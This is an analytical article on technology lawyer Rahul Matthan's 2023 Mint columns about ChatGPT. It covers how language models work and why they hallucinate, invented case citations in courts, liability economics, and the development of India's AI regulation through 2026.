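# Rahul Matthan's early commentary on ChatGPT and large language models

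## Rahul Matthan, his Mint column and the arrival of ChatGPT

Rahul Matthan is an Indian technology lawyer and a partner at the law firm Trilegal. He writes a weekly column on technology, law and society for the Indian newspaper Mint. The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the next thirteen months, Matthan wrote at least ten columns wholly or partly about ChatGPT and generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images or other content on request. He wrote enthusiastically about how the new systems would affect search engines, writers and artists, but he also discussed the problems they created for copyright and privacy law. Other topics included how India should regulate AI and how a country with many languages and uneven literacy might benefit from it.

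Trilegal lists Matthan as a partner in its Bengaluru office and the head of its technology, media and telecom practice. *LAOT Podcast #6*, an interview with him by the Indian legal blog Law and Other Things, describes him as a founding partner of the firm. His clients have included large telecom companies and internet and data service providers, and his work for them includes advice on regulation. He also helped the government prepare India's privacy law and sat on two official committees, one on non-personal data and one, for the Reserve Bank of India, on household finance. Both committees reported before ChatGPT existed. His columns on regulation therefore come from someone who has helped shape rules and who earns his living advising the companies that must follow them. That advisory work is relevant when he asks regulators to regulate lightly, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong.

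Matthan kept up his Trilegal practice and his Mint column throughout 2022 and 2023. The first of his two books, *Privacy 3.0*, had come out in 2018. The second, *The Third Way*, came out during the ChatGPT boom, and he presented it as his latest book in a column of the same name on 18 October 2023. His current biographies also list two roles without start dates, so he may not have held them when he wrote the early columns. One is a seat on Trilegal's board, which followed many years on its management committee. The other, listed in the Carnegie Endowment's short profile *Rahul Matthan*, is adviser to India's Ministry of Finance on digital public infrastructure, a recurring subject in his writing.

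Matthan republishes his Mint columns on his site, Ex Machina. Most of the posts are the newspaper text with links added. Some, such as *AI Has a GDPR Problem* from April 2023, are slightly longer than the printed version. The site began as something of an experiment, a newsletter whose readers could "collect" a post as a digital token. By 2025 it had more than 2,600 subscribers.

### How a language model answers a question

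ChatGPT is a chat window on top of a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Vahanwala (2025) notes in *On Generative AI* that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had 175 billion parameters.

Training sets those numbers. The program takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every possible "token", which may be only part of a word). It then compares those probabilities with the word that actually follows, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. This process repeats over hundreds of billions of words.

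To answer a question, the finished model repeats one step:

1. It takes the question, plus whatever it has written of the answer so far, as its starting text.
2. It computes a probability for each candidate next token.
3. It picks one, usually from among the likeliest, and adds it to the text.
4. It goes back to the beginning with the longer text, until it produces a marker that ends the answer.

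The probability of a whole answer w₁ … wₙ to a question q is therefore a product of these single steps:

P(w₁ … wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

No term in that product represents truth. The model's answers are often right because people have written many true sentences down repeatedly, which makes those sentences probable. If a user asks for the capital of Karnataka, "Bengaluru" will be by far the most probable word, but the answer to a question about an obscure point of tenancy law may be wrong. The model's training text contained thousands of citations, so it can produce the form of one (two party names, a year, a law report, a page number) whether or not the case exists, and an invented citation will look just as good as a real one.

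Such an error is called a hallucination, meaning a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) also counts answers that are logically inconsistent or unfaithful to the text a user supplied, but for a lawyer the danger lies in false statements presented as fact.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess instead of admitting they don't know because of how developers train and test them. They compare the models to students facing a hard exam. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.3 points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. If the test took off a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would earn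 an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and leaving the answer blank would be better. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual procedures resemble the first test. They treat the underlying error as an ordinary statistical one, a failure to sort valid statements from invalid ones. Models were still making it when they wrote, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release.

### What was new on 30 November 2022

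Matthan had already used a language model when ChatGPT arrived. In *Does AI Copy?*, a February 2023 column, he said he had used GPT-3 to write one of his 2022 columns, partly to see whether it would get past his editors. He did not say which column.

GPT-3, though, was mainly for programmers. OpenAI offered it through an interface that other software could call, and charged by use. ChatGPT put a newer model behind a plain text box that anyone could use for free. Goodman identified that model as GPT-3.5 and put its training text at around 300 billion words in *Will generative AI and innovative text solutions power the first robot lawyers*, an article written within weeks of the launch. OpenAI had also added a second round of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model towards those they prefer. That round helped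 turn a program that continues text into one that responds to requests.

The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to the ABA Journal's *How ChatGPT and other AI platforms could dramatically reshape the legal industry*. Subhashis Banerjee, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, thought it the closest any AI had come to passing the Turing test, in which a machine must hold a conversation without the other party detecting that it is a machine. In *The conundrum of ChatGPT*, Banerjee (2023) said it could write such things as essays, letters, poetry in a requested style and snippets of computer code, but left open whether any of this amounted to reasoning.

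In *Momentous Change*, published on 4 January 2023, Matthan compared the excitement about ChatGPT with what he had felt more than twenty years earlier on first trying the search engine that became Google. He described ChatGPT as a kind of super-search that finds information anywhere on the internet and compiles it into readable prose. That is a fair description of the user's experience, but it misstates how ChatGPT worked at the time. ChatGPT did not look anything up; it generated its answers from parameters that OpenAI had fixed during training. A reader who took it for a search engine would have trusted its answers too much.

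### Digital public infrastructure

Matthan rarely writes about AI in India without referring to digital public infrastructure, or DPI. The term means shared digital systems, such as those for identity, payments and data sharing, on which public bodies and private companies build their services. In the interview with Law and Other Things, he stressed that these systems are open, so others can connect to them without a licence from a private owner, and interoperable, so they can be stacked like Lego bricks.

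His example of how it began is Aadhaar, which India started around 2008 and 2009 to give every resident a unique identity. Other countries issue identity numbers too, but Aadhaar was digital from the start, and other computer systems could query it. Banks could therefore check new customers' identities electronically, far more cheaply than with paper documents, and could afford to open accounts for people they would once have turned away. Matthan cites a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, a body owned by central banks, for the estimate that India achieved in nine years a level of financial inclusion that would otherwise have taken 47. He gives DPI nearly all the credit. Ex Machina lists a column of 11 October 2023, *No Time for False Modesty*, in which he answered critics of India's record on financial inclusion.

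In *Looking Back on 2023*, Matthan (2023) treated DPI and artificial intelligence as the two stories of the year, writing that DPI had taken its rightful place on the world stage and that AI had come into its own.

### The columns in order

The following columns from 2023 are about generative AI. The dates are from Ex Machina, and Mint may have printed a column on a slightly different day.

- 4 January, *Momentous Change*: ChatGPT threatens search engines and the advertising that pays for most of the internet.
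- 8 February, *Existential Angst*: writers and artists fear for their work as earlier trades did, and will need new skills.
- 15 February, *Does AI Copy?*: an image in an artist's style is not, in his view, a copy in the sense of copyright law.
- 5 April, *Inflection Point*: generative AI, joined to machine translation and DPI, could speed up India's development.
- 12 April, *Pro-Innovation AI Regulation*, which Ex Machina lists under that date: India should follow the British government's flexible approach when it comes to regulate AI.
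- 26 April, *AI Has a GDPR Problem*: language models clash with the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, and the law may be the part that needs changing.
- 26 July, *MAD AI Disease*: developers are running short of text to train on, and progress may stall.
- 6 December, *Human Writing*: machines may come to produce most writing, at some cost to human communication.
- 13 December, *AI for the Global South*: richer countries are writing AI rules around their own fears, and poorer ones need a say.
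- 27 December, *Looking Back on 2023*: a review of the year in DPI and AI.

The 18 October column, *The Third Way*, is not on the list because its subject is data governance. It is still relevant because it sets out what Matthan calls the techno-legal approach, which governs data partly by law and partly by rules built into the technical systems. He had developed this idea before he had to decide what to do about chatbots.

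Among Matthan's related columns, Ex Machina lists *Built-in Bias* (24 May), on AI in healthcare, and *Musical Intelligence* (21 June), which argues, according to its summary, that only musicians who embrace AI will survive the change. Ex Machina also carries *Proof of Humanness* (23 August), on Worldcoin, a project to let people prove that they are human in a world full of AI. Matthan then wrote *Managing AI Disruption* (27 September), on how societies respond to disruptive technology, and *Governing the Governors* (29 November), on the upheaval around OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

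The Ex Machina archive is incomplete. Its oldest post, from 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, is about types of entrepreneur, and the next, a week later, reviews the year in technology policy. Matthan could therefore have written a column on ChatGPT in the first half of December. *Momentous Change*, in which he describes testing the chatbot's limits, reads like a first report, but this only hints that there was no earlier column. For 2023 the archive holds 41 weekly columns out of a possible 52. Three of the missing weeks are consecutive, 8, 15 and 22 March, around OpenAI's release of GPT-4, which he might be expected to have written about given his interests. Matthan keeps a fuller archive on a separate website, to which he directs readers in *Learning not Copying*, a 2025 column.

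No title or summary among the surviving 2023 columns mentions hallucination, and none concerns the work of lawyers, which is odd because Matthan runs a law firm's technology practice. The first column in the archive that is clearly about lawyers' work is *A Tidal Wave of Disruption*, which Ex Machina dates to 13 November 2024. In it, Matthan asks how firms will train senior lawyers once AI does the work of junior ones.

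## What the models could do, how far to trust them, and what lawyers should expect

Matthan based his early claims about ChatGPT partly on his own use of it. In *Momentous Change*, he wrote that he had seen programmers debug code with it and people with no training turn plain descriptions into programs. He also wrote that students were preparing assignments with it and that he had used it for his own weekly articles. Five weeks later, he went much further in *Existential Angst*, writing that large language models could extract useful information from the far recesses of human knowledge better than any person alive or dead. He wrote that columnists and academics would not be able to match the models' research, and that novelists would soon be unable to compete with them. In December 2023, he wrote in *Human Writing* that the models could answer "pretty much any question".

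These claims describe the range of tasks the models could do, but not how accurately they did them. Matthan mentioned in January that he had asked ChatGPT questions to test its limits, but he did not report what limits he found.

In April 2023, Matthan described himself as "bullish on AI" in a reply to an Indian open letter that called for immediate regulation. He expected AI to make many existing jobs irrelevant and new jobs, requiring new skills, to replace them. He also saw the models' emergent behaviour, which their developers did not program or foresee, as a strength.

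He supported this in *Existential Angst* with examples from history. The Luddites smashed mechanical looms, early motoring laws made someone walk ahead of each car with a red flag, and American musicians spent $500,000 on advertisements against recorded sound in cinemas. Each time, the people whose living was at stake had resisted. He thought their fears were arguably justified, but that new technology had always made room for something new. This time, he argued, the new skill would be writing prompts, the instructions a user gives the model, because ChatGPT was only as good as its prompts. He made the same argument a little more cautiously in a later Ex Machina column, probably the untitled one of 14 June 2023, where he wrote that displaced jobs would "more likely than not" make way for others. He also compared AI there to electricity, which people live with safely although live wires run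 less than an inch behind the plaster.

The musicians fit his argument poorly. He reported their complaint that 300 players in Hollywood could put thousands of cinema musicians out of work. Sound film did create jobs, but a pianist in a Pennsylvania cinema could not count on getting one of them. The claim that new jobs will appear is about the whole economy over decades, and it can be true even if most of the people who lose their work never recover it. Matthan did not say how long the change would take or who would be hurt by it. By December he was listing the fear for jobs among the "usual tropes" of AI discussions, and he considered the possible loss of human communication more serious.

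### What he left out

Matthan did not discuss hallucination in any of the columns quoted so far. No 2023 column of his on that subject or on legal work survives, so his views on both that year are unknown and cannot be inferred from his enthusiasm elsewhere.

The gap is clearest in *AI Has a GDPR Problem*, which describes how language models clash with European privacy law: they use personal data without consent, need more of it than the law allows, and keep it too long. Matthan left out the law's requirement that personal data be accurate. He did mention the Italian regulator's action against ChatGPT, and one of that regulator's complaints in March 2023 was that ChatGPT's information about people did not always match the facts.

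In June 2023, in Mata v. Avianca, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Matthan's columns listed on Ex Machina for that month are about road freight, the fear of new technology, and music. The archive has gaps, so he may have written about the case elsewhere.

### The sceptics of 2023

Banerjee, the Delhi computer scientist, had published a more doubtful assessment in March 2023. He was impressed by how well the models worked and wrote that most people would not have believed it possible ten years earlier. But a language model learns by induction, picking up patterns from a huge number of examples, and he saw no clear reason why that should ever produce deduction, which is working out what must follow from given premises. He also thought the models could not form real hypotheses about causes, because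 correlations in data cannot establish what causes what without experiments or reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Factual mistakes were already common, and he feared that ordinary readers would trust the text because it was so fluent.

Other specialists were reaching similar conclusions about false statements. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will ...*, reported for the Associated Press that some now thought the problem could not be fixed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more hopeful, and had predicted on a visit to Delhi that June that hallucination would be much less of a problem within a year and a half or two years.

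Matthan never wrote that the models' errors would go away, so his commentary does not clearly put him on Altman's side. His closest remark was the one about prompts, which implies that a user who gets a poor answer should ask a better question. But that remark was about skill, and it does not seem enough to show that he had a theory of hallucination. Banerjee thought the problem came from how the models learn, which no prompt would fix.

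Matthan and Banerjee disagreed less about work than their tone suggests. Both thought that routine jobs were at risk. Matthan was sure that other jobs would replace them, while Banerjee left the question open and asked what would still be worth learning if a machine could write essays and code. Banerjee hoped that students might spend less time memorising facts and more time reasoning, but he also warned that relying too heavily on the models would limit both students and teachers. A year and a half later, Matthan came to share a version of that worry about his own profession.

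Banerjee's doubt about deduction no longer holds, because language models have since written original mathematical proofs that other programs have checked line by line. His warning about factual mistakes has held up much better. A proof contains everything needed to check it, but a factual claim does not. If a model did not learn from its training text whether a High Court decided a particular case in 1987, it cannot work out the answer by reasoning.

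### Why the errors persist

Kalai and colleagues, who compared models to students guessing in an exam, also explain where the errors begin. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of spelling from millions of examples, but knowing one person's birthday doesn't help it work out another's. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from its first round of training should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Case citations are much like birthdays. Thousands of documents repeat the details of a famous constitutional judgment, but a minor ruling on a lease may appear in one or two.

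How often a model hallucinates therefore depends heavily on the subject. When Volk and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT about scientific topics with a broad, settled consensus, only 0.6% of the academic references it gave were invented, a far lower rate than earlier studies had found. That figure should give lawyers little comfort, because they often need an obscure authority that nobody on the other side has noticed.

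The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to change the marking. A test would state a confidence threshold t, give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect this score from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The result is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model scores best by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise saying it doesn't know. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model is 70% confident in a citation, giving it would score 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points on average, so the model should say it doesn't know. Under ordinary marking, with no penalty for wrong answers, the model should give the citation because doing so would score 0.7 points on average.

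If this account is right, both camps of 2023 were partly wrong. The errors aren't permanent, since a model can always decline to answer, but they won't fade just because models become more capable if developers keep rewarding guesses. A chatbot that often admits ignorance is also harder to sell, because it is less pleasant to use than one that always has an answer. Law firms are unusual customers because one invented case can harm them more than many unanswered questions.

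### The test of legal work

In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), Rahul Hemrajani gave the same assignments in Indian law to a junior lawyer and several models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Llama. The assignments covered spotting the legal issues in a set of facts, drafting, giving advice, research and legal reasoning. Advanced law students rated the results for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness.

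The models did best at drafting and issue spotting, where they often equalled or beat the junior lawyer. They did badly at specialised legal research and frequently invented material. Kalai and colleagues' account would roughly predict this, because a competent lease follows a form that appears thousands of times in the training data, while the answer to a research question may depend on a single court judgment.

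Hemrajani's experiment included only one junior lawyer, too few to represent the profession, and the students may have rewarded answers that read well, which is the weakness Banerjee warned about. Models have also improved since then. Many legal research products now search a database of real judgments first and have the model write from the results. This makes invented cases less likely, but the model can still misdescribe a real one.

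Invented cases have kept reaching the courts. Damien Charlotin, a lecturer and data scientist in Paris, keeps a public database of legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced hallucinated content. The Law Gazette (2026) put its total at 1,598 on 9 June 2026, including 1,115 in the United States and 59 in the United Kingdom. Those caught include large firms as well as overworked sole practitioners. The latest at the time was Pinsent Masons, a large international firm.

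The total shows that the problem continued in practice after Altman's two years had passed. It does not show that models have become less reliable, because it is cumulative and many more lawyers use chatbots now than in 2023. Nor does it give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. It probably also understates the problem. David Howorth, a director at the legal software company Avvoka, wrote on LinkedIn that false citations are the most obvious kind of AI error, since a cited rule either exists or doesn't and someone will eventually look. A real judgment cited for something it never decided is much harder to catch.

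In March 2023 a judge of India's Punjab and Haryana High Court asked ChatGPT about the principles of bail in cases of cruelty, but made clear that its answer had no bearing on the merits of the case. That August the Delhi High Court held that ChatGPT's answers could not be the basis for deciding questions of law or fact, in a trademark dispute where lawyers for the shoemaker Christian Louboutin had relied on them. In December 2024 the Bengaluru bench of the income tax tribunal issued an order in a case called Buckeye Trust that relied on judgments that did not exist. The tribunal withdrew the order soon afterwards.

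The Kerala High Court responded to such risks in July 2025 with a written policy for the state's district courts. It bars judges from using AI tools to reach findings or decide cases, and requires them to check the output when they use the tools for permitted purposes. Banerjee asked in 2023 whether the developer, the people who wrote the training text or the user should answer for a chatbot's mistakes. So far, courts have held the person who signs the document responsible.

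### What Matthan came to fear for lawyers

In late 2024 Matthan described a conference in Singapore where he had shared a panel with lawyers from four continents. His account, *AI adoption by law firms may result in a talent crunch* (Matthan, 2024), is the Mint version of *A Tidal Wave of Disruption*. Every firm on the panel already used AI to draft documents, from simple memos to basic contracts, and to do research, either summarising the current law or identifying the issues that a set of facts might raise. Some had also bought products that review merger documents and pick out risks for lawyers to negotiate.

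Clients were pushing the firms to use AI because they wanted more efficient service. But they also forbade firms to train AI on their information, and often insisted that prompts contain nothing sensitive. This makes AI less useful, because a lawyer who has to leave the specifics out of a question will tend to get a general answer, and much of the value of legal advice lies in how it deals with those specifics.

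The warning in the subheading is that if AI takes over entry-level work, fewer lawyers will learn to do what AI cannot. Research, first drafts and document review earn a firm money and teach junior lawyers to tell a strong argument from a weak one. A firm that gives those tasks to software saves the junior's salary immediately, while the shortage of experienced lawyers comes perhaps ten years later and may affect some other firm. Individual firms therefore have little reason to pay for the training.

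This is a serious problem for the 2023 argument. Unlike the jobs that the weavers and cinema musicians lost, a junior lawyer's job is also the route to a senior one, so removing it damages work that the machine has not taken. This also matters for hallucination, because somebody has to notice when a citation is wrong or a real case is cited for more than it decided, and people learn to do that largely by doing research themselves. Firms could perhaps train juniors by having them check the machine's work against the original judgments, but it is unclear whether that teaches as much as doing the research from scratch.

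Matthan had already become slightly more open that spring to the idea that AI could replace people. The Ex Machina summary of *Getting AI to Work for You*, from 17 April 2024, says that AI "might eventually replace us", though it still had a long way to go, and recommends learning to use it in the meantime. The summary gives the same practical advice as *Existential Angst* but omits the assurance that history will repeat itself.

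Matthan (2025) returned to the subject in October with *Human curiosity will see us through the AI revolution*. He began by observing that people usually overestimate the disruption a technology will cause in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. He then asked whether everyone should simply wait for the benefits, or whether AI was somehow different. In 2023 he had treated the historical record as settling that question. The headline suggests that he was still hopeful, this time because of human curiosity. He still used the old examples: the loom made clothing cheaper, the sewing machine brought ready-to-wear fashion, and electric street lights gave people more use of the evening. In each case he described a gain to the public but did not say what became of the hand weavers, the tailors or the lamplighters.

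## How India should regulate generative AI

On 3 April 2023 three prominent Indians published an open letter about AI. Rajiv Kumar was a former vice-chairman of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. Sridhar Vembu ran the software company Zoho, and Sharad Sharma had co-founded the iSPIRT Foundation, a technology think tank. According to Metro Vaartha's *Eminent faces warn of catastrophic consequences of AI for humanity*, they thought AI could let India skip slow stages of growth but could also put millions of jobs at risk almost overnight. They were also troubled that the people who build generative models cannot explain the models' emergent properties.

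Matthan's reply, *Pro-Innovation AI Regulation*, appeared nine days later. He did not say who wrote the letter, but he described it as the work of a few notable people, published the week before and apparently inspired by the Future of Life Institute. The American non-profit had just asked developers for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

Matthan took the Indian letter to mean that doom would follow unless India regulated at once, but its reported demands were milder. LatestLY's *Several organisations call for debate to create blueprint* describes a request for a national debate and for India to use the six months to draw up its own AI blueprint. The three also sent the government a proposal for an AI policy. Vembu separately called on Twitter for binding rules to force openness and prevent monopolies. The demand for liability came from the Future of Life Institute,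 as Inc42's *AI Could Be Potentially Catastrophic, Need Regulation To Tame It* notes, so Matthan was in effect answering both letters.

### The argument of the column

Matthan agreed that India should start thinking about regulation, because AI would spread everywhere and make many existing frameworks redundant. But he objected to the approach in the American and European proposals, which dealt with harms that people had already seen, such as discrimination by systems trained on biased human data, or companies using personal information for purposes nobody had agreed to. He accepted that governments should fix these problems, but thought that rules built around past harms would always arrive late for a technology that changes so quickly.

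He had a good example available in the European law. In August 2023, Mehra pointed out in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that its drafts paid little attention to generative AI until ChatGPT appeared.

Matthan argued that generative AI differs from earlier software because it is adaptive, drawing inferences its developers never envisaged, and autonomous, making decisions that may have nothing to do with their intentions. "Autonomous" was a strong word for a chatbot that wrote text when asked, but it fits today's AI agents much better, since they carry out long tasks on their own.

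Matthan therefore concluded that if the law held developers "personally liable" for emergent behaviour, they would have to shut down further development. They would be paying damages for the quality that makes the technology valuable. The open letter cited the same fact, that nobody fully understands what these models will do, as a reason for caution.

Matthan wanted a set of very high-level principles stating what AI systems should and should not do. Sector regulators, which each supervise one field such as banking or telecoms, would use these principles to spot harms and correct them before they spread. Britain had just proposed this approach, and he advised India to follow it when it was ready to regulate.

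Sector regulation doesn't fully address emergent behaviour, because that behaviour arises in the model, while a sector regulator supervises the businesses that use it. Suppose banks, hospitals and phone companies all build on one model, and it starts generating false customer records. The banking regulator can order banks to stop using the model, but the telecom regulator may have to discover the same fault for itself, and neither supervises the company that could fix it.

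### Three foreign models

Matthan presented the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, issued by a White House office, as the American model and called it predictably laissez-faire. It called for safe systems, privacy and an end to algorithmic discrimination but did not specify what companies had to do. The Blueprint never became binding. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further by requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In July 2026 S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, said that the loudest opponent of AI regulation was now controlling access to certain frontier models, as quoted in Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

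Matthan disliked the European proposal for its "excruciating detail". It would require companies with high-risk systems to evaluate risks continually, train only on error-free data and keep audit trails, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It became law in 2024 with a top fine of 7%. By then legislators had added duties for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and had softened the data rule so that companies must remove errors only as far as possible. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, in some cases by 16 months. Matthan was therefore right that Europe would struggle to keep up, although the late additions show that a detailed law can still be adapted to unexpected developments.

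The British government promised to "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation", DW reported at the time. Matthan stressed that its principles would have no statutory force. He did not mention that, in the same paper, the government expected Parliament to give regulators a legal duty to consider them later, which Parliament never did. Regulators published their plans in 2024, and the Labour government elected that July promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. Britain's experience shows that a large economy can go for years without an AI statute, but it offers little evidence of whether the principles prevented any harm.

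### Must liability stop development?

Matthan treated the unpredictability of models as a reason to spare developers from liability, but it can equally be a reason to hold them liable. The developer decides how long to test a model, whom to release it to and how closely to monitor it afterwards, while a stranger injured by the model has no control over any of this. The developer can also buy insurance and spread the premium across its customers. The common law has long held keepers of wild animals liable for the damage the animals do, however careful the keepers were, because wild animals are unpredictable.

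Indian law has its own version of this rule. After a gas leak in Delhi in 1985, the Supreme Court held in M.C. Mehta v. Union of India that a company running a hazardous industry must compensate the people it injures even if it took every care. India's chemical industry has continued to operate under that rule.

Whether a developer would stop depends on the amounts. Suppose a company expects a profit of ₹100 million from a model that has a 10% chance of doing ₹300 million of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is 10% of ₹300 million, or ₹30 million. Better testing and monitoring would cost ₹8 million and cut the chance to 2%, reducing the expected harm to ₹6 million.

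| Rule (amounts in ₹ million) | Spent on precautions | Expected damages paid | Expected loss left with victims | Developer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Liability only for carelessness | 8 | 0 | 6 | 92 |
| Liability for all harm | 8 | 6 | 0 | 86 |

With no liability, the company has no financial reason to spend the ₹8 million on precautions. Under either of the other rules, it takes the precautions and continues development. Under full liability, it would close only if it expected to earn less than ₹14 million, the combined cost of the precautions and the remaining damages. Liability therefore halts only those projects whose profits are smaller than the harm they do plus the cost of limiting it.

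Matthan's argument is much stronger when a model mostly benefits people who pay little for it. Suppose the company earns only ₹10 million, but poor farmers gain another ₹50 million from using its model for free. Full liability would make the company close the service, and the country would lose 10 + 50 − 14 = ₹46 million of net benefit. A flat subsidy of ₹5 million would keep the service open and preserve the company's incentive to test it properly, but the government would have to recognise the problem and pay the subsidy. Insurance is also harder, because insurers have no accident record for emergent behaviour from which to estimate the 10% or the 2%. Large American companies could absorb that uncertainty more easily than an Indian start-up.

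Liability rules have discouraged an industry in India before. The nuclear liability act of 2010 let the operator of a power plant recover damages from its suppliers, and foreign reactor makers largely stayed away. Parliament replaced the act in December 2025. Matthan's phrase "personally liable" may also have meant individual engineers, who could lose everything they own over one mistake. If so, his fear is reasonable, but a law can put the liability on the company instead.

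Liability does too little to reduce the largest risks. Suppose a firm worth ₹500 million runs a 1% risk of causing ₹20 billion of harm. The expected harm is ₹200 million, but the firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only ₹5 million. It therefore won't spend ₹8 million on a precaution that would remove the risk. Compulsory insurance and inspection before release would help.

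In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the AI policy publication Transformer described the SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft with one Republican backer. The Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. This liability is very close to the kind Matthan said would end development, and it has been proposed in the country where most of the leading developers work. The Act is not law, so it can't yet be used to test his prediction.

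### Principles that nobody has to follow

The other half of his proposal, principles without statutory force, faces a more practical objection. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, describes a widow in Hyderabad who lost her family's subsidised rice because a computer system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. The state of Telangana used the system to check welfare claims, and it dropped thousands of families. Officials did not have to explain or review the decisions, and the families had to prove that they were poor.

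That system matched records and did not generate text, so it isn't an example of emergent behaviour, but it does show a gap in the sector approach. The Reserve Bank of India regulates banks, but no comparable regulator oversees state welfare departments. A statute could have given the widow a right to a human decision and somewhere to enforce it, whereas she could only have cited a principle of fairness. Pattanaik wants an AI act that binds the state as well as companies.

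A ministry can also easily withdraw rules that it issues on its own. In March 2024, the IT ministry told companies to get permission before releasing "unreliable" models. Industry protested, and about two weeks later the ministry dropped the requirement. Matthan might call that agility, but companies planning products faced two policy changes in that time.

### The Third Way and whether it reaches AI

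Six months after recommending the British model for AI, Matthan described an Indian model for data. *The Third Way* starts from Anu Bradford's book *Digital Empires*, which divides the digital world into a market-driven American system, a state-driven Chinese system and a rights-driven European system. Matthan thought the American and Chinese systems were more alike than either country would admit, because both leave the daily governance of digital life to technology companies, though China supervises its companies strictly. The American system ends up serving shareholders, while the Chinese system serves national security. Europe writes the rules itself, but only after harm has occurred.

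His alternative was to keep Europe's rights and build them into the infrastructure. India's systems for sharing financial data show how this can work:

1. A lender that wants to see an applicant's bank records sends a request through a licensed intermediary.
2. The request states which records it wants, for what purpose and for how long.
3. The applicant approves or refuses.
4. If the applicant approves, the bank sends the records in encrypted form, so that the intermediary cannot read them.

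A lender can still use the data illegally once it has them, but it can't obtain them through the system without consent. Matthan credited the underlying idea, that code can act as law, to the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig.

The column never mentions AI, and only part of its method applies to generative models. Software can check whether a person has consented before it releases a record, but it has no equally simple test for whether a paragraph is defamatory or a medical answer is safe. Matthan had also written that developers can't foresee what their models will do. Technical rules can control which data go into training, which other systems an AI agent may access, and whether a generated video carries a label, but they can't guarantee that the model's judgment is sound.

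India also lacks the leverage that made the approach work for data. Apps have to follow the rules of India's payment and identity systems because they need to connect to those systems, but ChatGPT reached Indian users without connecting to any of them.

India's IT ministry has begun extending its consent-based data-sharing architecture to AI training. It launched a handbook on this in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026).

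### Indian policy from 2023 to 2026

When Matthan wrote his April 2023 column, the government already leaned towards his view. That month it told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI, in a statement quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Carnegie found that policy had swung between hands-off and interventionist positions since 2022. But two months later the IT ministry said it would regulate AI through a planned Digital India Act and "through the prism of user harm". By December Krishnan was promising a light touch, which he compared with the freedom India had given its software industry in the 1990s (Das, 2023, *'AI regulations will ideally be light touch, though harm is concerning'*). The permission rule followed in March 2024.

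In January 2025 the ministry published a report recommending principles and light supervision, which was close to what Matthan had asked for. Matthan (2025), in *AI regulation report*, found the recommendations largely uncontroversial but thought the reasoning borrowed too much from the Global North. He argued that rich countries use AI to improve societies that already work well and can do without some of its benefits. India needed AI to reach people who had not benefited from progress: "AI is not a luxury. It is a necessity." He therefore thought India should accept more risk than richer countries would.

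His position had changed since 2023, when he advised India to follow Britain. His argument also doesn't address who would bear the extra risk. The people he most wanted AI to reach, like the widow in Hyderabad, are the least able to challenge a mistake. A country can reasonably accept more errors in return for wider access, but this is fair only if somebody corrects the errors quickly. That requires enforceable duties, which light-touch regulation tends to leave out.

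In July 2025 the ministry set up a committee to draft national guidelines. Its members included Matthan and Sharad Sharma, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). Sharma co-wrote the letter that Matthan had answered two years earlier. The guidelines, published on 5 November, set out seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint". They relied on existing laws, voluntary measures and what the law firm AZB & Partners, in *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), calls techno-legal instruments.

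The guidelines look much like Matthan's 2023 column with the techno-legal approach added, but there is no evidence that he caused this result. He was one of several committee members, and the committee built on the January report, which already favoured principles. The law firm JSA's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025) notes that the committee developed the seven principles from a Reserve Bank report. The guidelines were also less absolute than Matthan's column, and recommended grading liability by a company's role, the level of risk and the care the company had taken.

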